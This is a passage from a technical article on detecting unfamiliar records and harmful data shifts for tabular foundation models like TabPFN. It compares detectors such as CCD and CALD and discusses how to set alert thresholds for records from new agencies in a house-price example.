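Suppose a flat from a new agency is at a distance of 0.9 from its nearest neighbours, and each reference set contains 999 homes. If that distance exceeds 989 of the scores for homes from familiar agencies, the flat gets a normal score of 2.3 and looks suspicious. If the distance exceeds only 600 of the scores for homes from held-out agencies, the flat gets a normal score of 0.25 and looks ordinary.

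The weights favour distances that change little for new customers or patients. A distance keeps its full relative weight if S is 0.5 and gets a relative weight of 0.4 if S is 0.8. If the model remains confident about 40% of the held-out rows, a is 0.4 and confidence contributes 0.4 / 1.4, or 29%, of the final weight.

### Results on 14 tables

Wu and colleagues compared 17 detectors on 14 tables, using new groups or later periods for the test. The unknown class was usually the smallest class with at least 30 rows, and it never appeared in the context. These are some of the mean AUROC values, in percent:

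| Detector | New groups | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| CCD | 81.8 | 86.5 |
| TabPFN's joint probability | 74.9 | Not reported |
| Tuned nearest neighbours | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's hidden layers | 73.6 | 85.6 |
| Isolation forest | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| FoMo-0D | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| TabPFN's confidence | 56.6 | 67.6 |

With the random split, the hidden-layer distance scored almost as well as CCD. With new groups, the hidden-layer distance did slightly worse than a nearest-neighbour detector tuned to react as little as possible to newcomers. CCD beat that detector by 7.4 points on average and on 12 of the 14 tables (p = 0.0012). It also beat TabPFN's joint probability by 6.9 points and the hidden-layer distance by 8.2 points, but these differences were not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

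CCD still raises many false alarms. When set to catch 95% of the unknown-class rows, it also flagged an average of 50.3% of ordinary new rows. On its worst table, its AUROC was 48.8%, about chance.

The experiments also don't show how much the held-out reference contributes. Converting a single score into a position doesn't change the order of the rows, so it can't change that score's AUROC. The reference can affect the AUROC only through how CCD combines its four scores. Leaving out confidence lowered the AUROC by 3.3 points, while giving the three distances equal weights lowered it by 0.7. No reported variant uses familiar groups as the reference instead. The reference should help most in setting a threshold with a known false alarm rate for newcomers, but all three performance measures in the paper depend only on the order of the scores.

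The preprint omits its proofs. Its main guarantee assumes that existing and future groups are independent draws from the same population of groups. An agency from another country may differ from the existing agencies far more than they differ from one another, which would make the reference too low. The number of groups also matters, because ten thousand homes from five agencies provide only five examples of what a new agency looks like.

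### Harmless changes in whole batches

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for batches of 128 records. They called a shift harmful if it lowered a foundation model's accuracy by more than about 4.8 points. On census income data, the model was 9.4 points more accurate on the new records, yet 12 of 15 existing detectors raised an alarm every time.

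CALD briefly retrains the last layers of the model so that it contradicts its own predictions for the new batch but remains correct on a set of familiar labelled records. If the new batch is like the familiar data, these aims conflict and the error on the labelled records stays high, so an unusually low error triggers an alarm.

The averages below come from the published rates for seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. MMD is a statistical test that compares two batches, and GradOrth uses the model's gradients.

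| Method | Harmful shifts flagged | Harmless shifts left alone |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% |

MMD and nearest neighbours detected most harmful shifts largely because they raised an alarm for almost any shift. CALD with TabICL did better but still flagged more than four in ten harmless batches. For these results, Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to choose CALD's learning rate, which a company couldn't do in advance. They report similar average performance with a fixed rate, however. CALD would not be suitable for finding record A, because it can't score a single record and they exclude engineering errors from its scope.

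### Newcomers and mistyped values

With any detector, the house-price company could remove one agency at a time from the training data, score that agency's homes, and set the threshold from those scores. A threshold based on a random split may keep its intended false alarm rate only for agencies in the training data.

Raising the alert threshold to avoid false alarms on newcomers can let errors through. Suppose 1% of homes from familiar agencies are more than 1.2 from their nearest neighbour, and 1% of homes from held-out agencies are more than 2.5 from theirs. Record B in the earlier example was 2.1 from the nearest core point, so the 1.2 threshold would flag it but the 2.5 threshold would not. Record A and the mansion are much farther away and would still trigger alerts. As with any calibration data, someone should check the highest scores for errors before setting the threshold.

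The results for CCD don't carry over directly, because CCD is designed to detect unknown classes. Record A is a flat, and flats are a known class, so by the benchmark's definition a detector should accept it. One of CCD's distances ignores features that don't help separate the classes, and a typing error may be in one of them. The other two distances could still catch the error, but normal scores have an upper limit, just as conformal p-values have a lower one, so record A and the mansion could get the same score. CCD's confidence score also requires classes, so a model that predicts prices would need a different measure of uncertainty.

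Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on data with artificial outliers. They gave each cell a 2% chance of being multiplied by a random number between zero and a chosen limit. In a table with 20 features, about a third of the rows would contain at least one altered value. They report that TabPFN was very robust to these changes, while a standard neural network was not.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish what TabPFN would predict for record A. The published scores are averages over whole datasets, which can hide a few very wrong predictions. The paper describes the datasets as modified, so the context may have contained outliers too, and the model could have learned from them that extreme values were unreliable. A clean context would give it no examples of such values before record A. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) also found that TabPFN's performance remained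 stable, but it tested irrelevant features, correlated features and wrong outcome labels rather than extreme inputs.

The artificial errors suggested earlier for testing detectors can also test TabPFN's predictions. The company would keep the context clean, alter the record of one new home at a time, and compare the predicted price with the prediction for the correct record. If the homes come from held-out agencies, the same test can show how many correct records from new agencies the company's detector flags.
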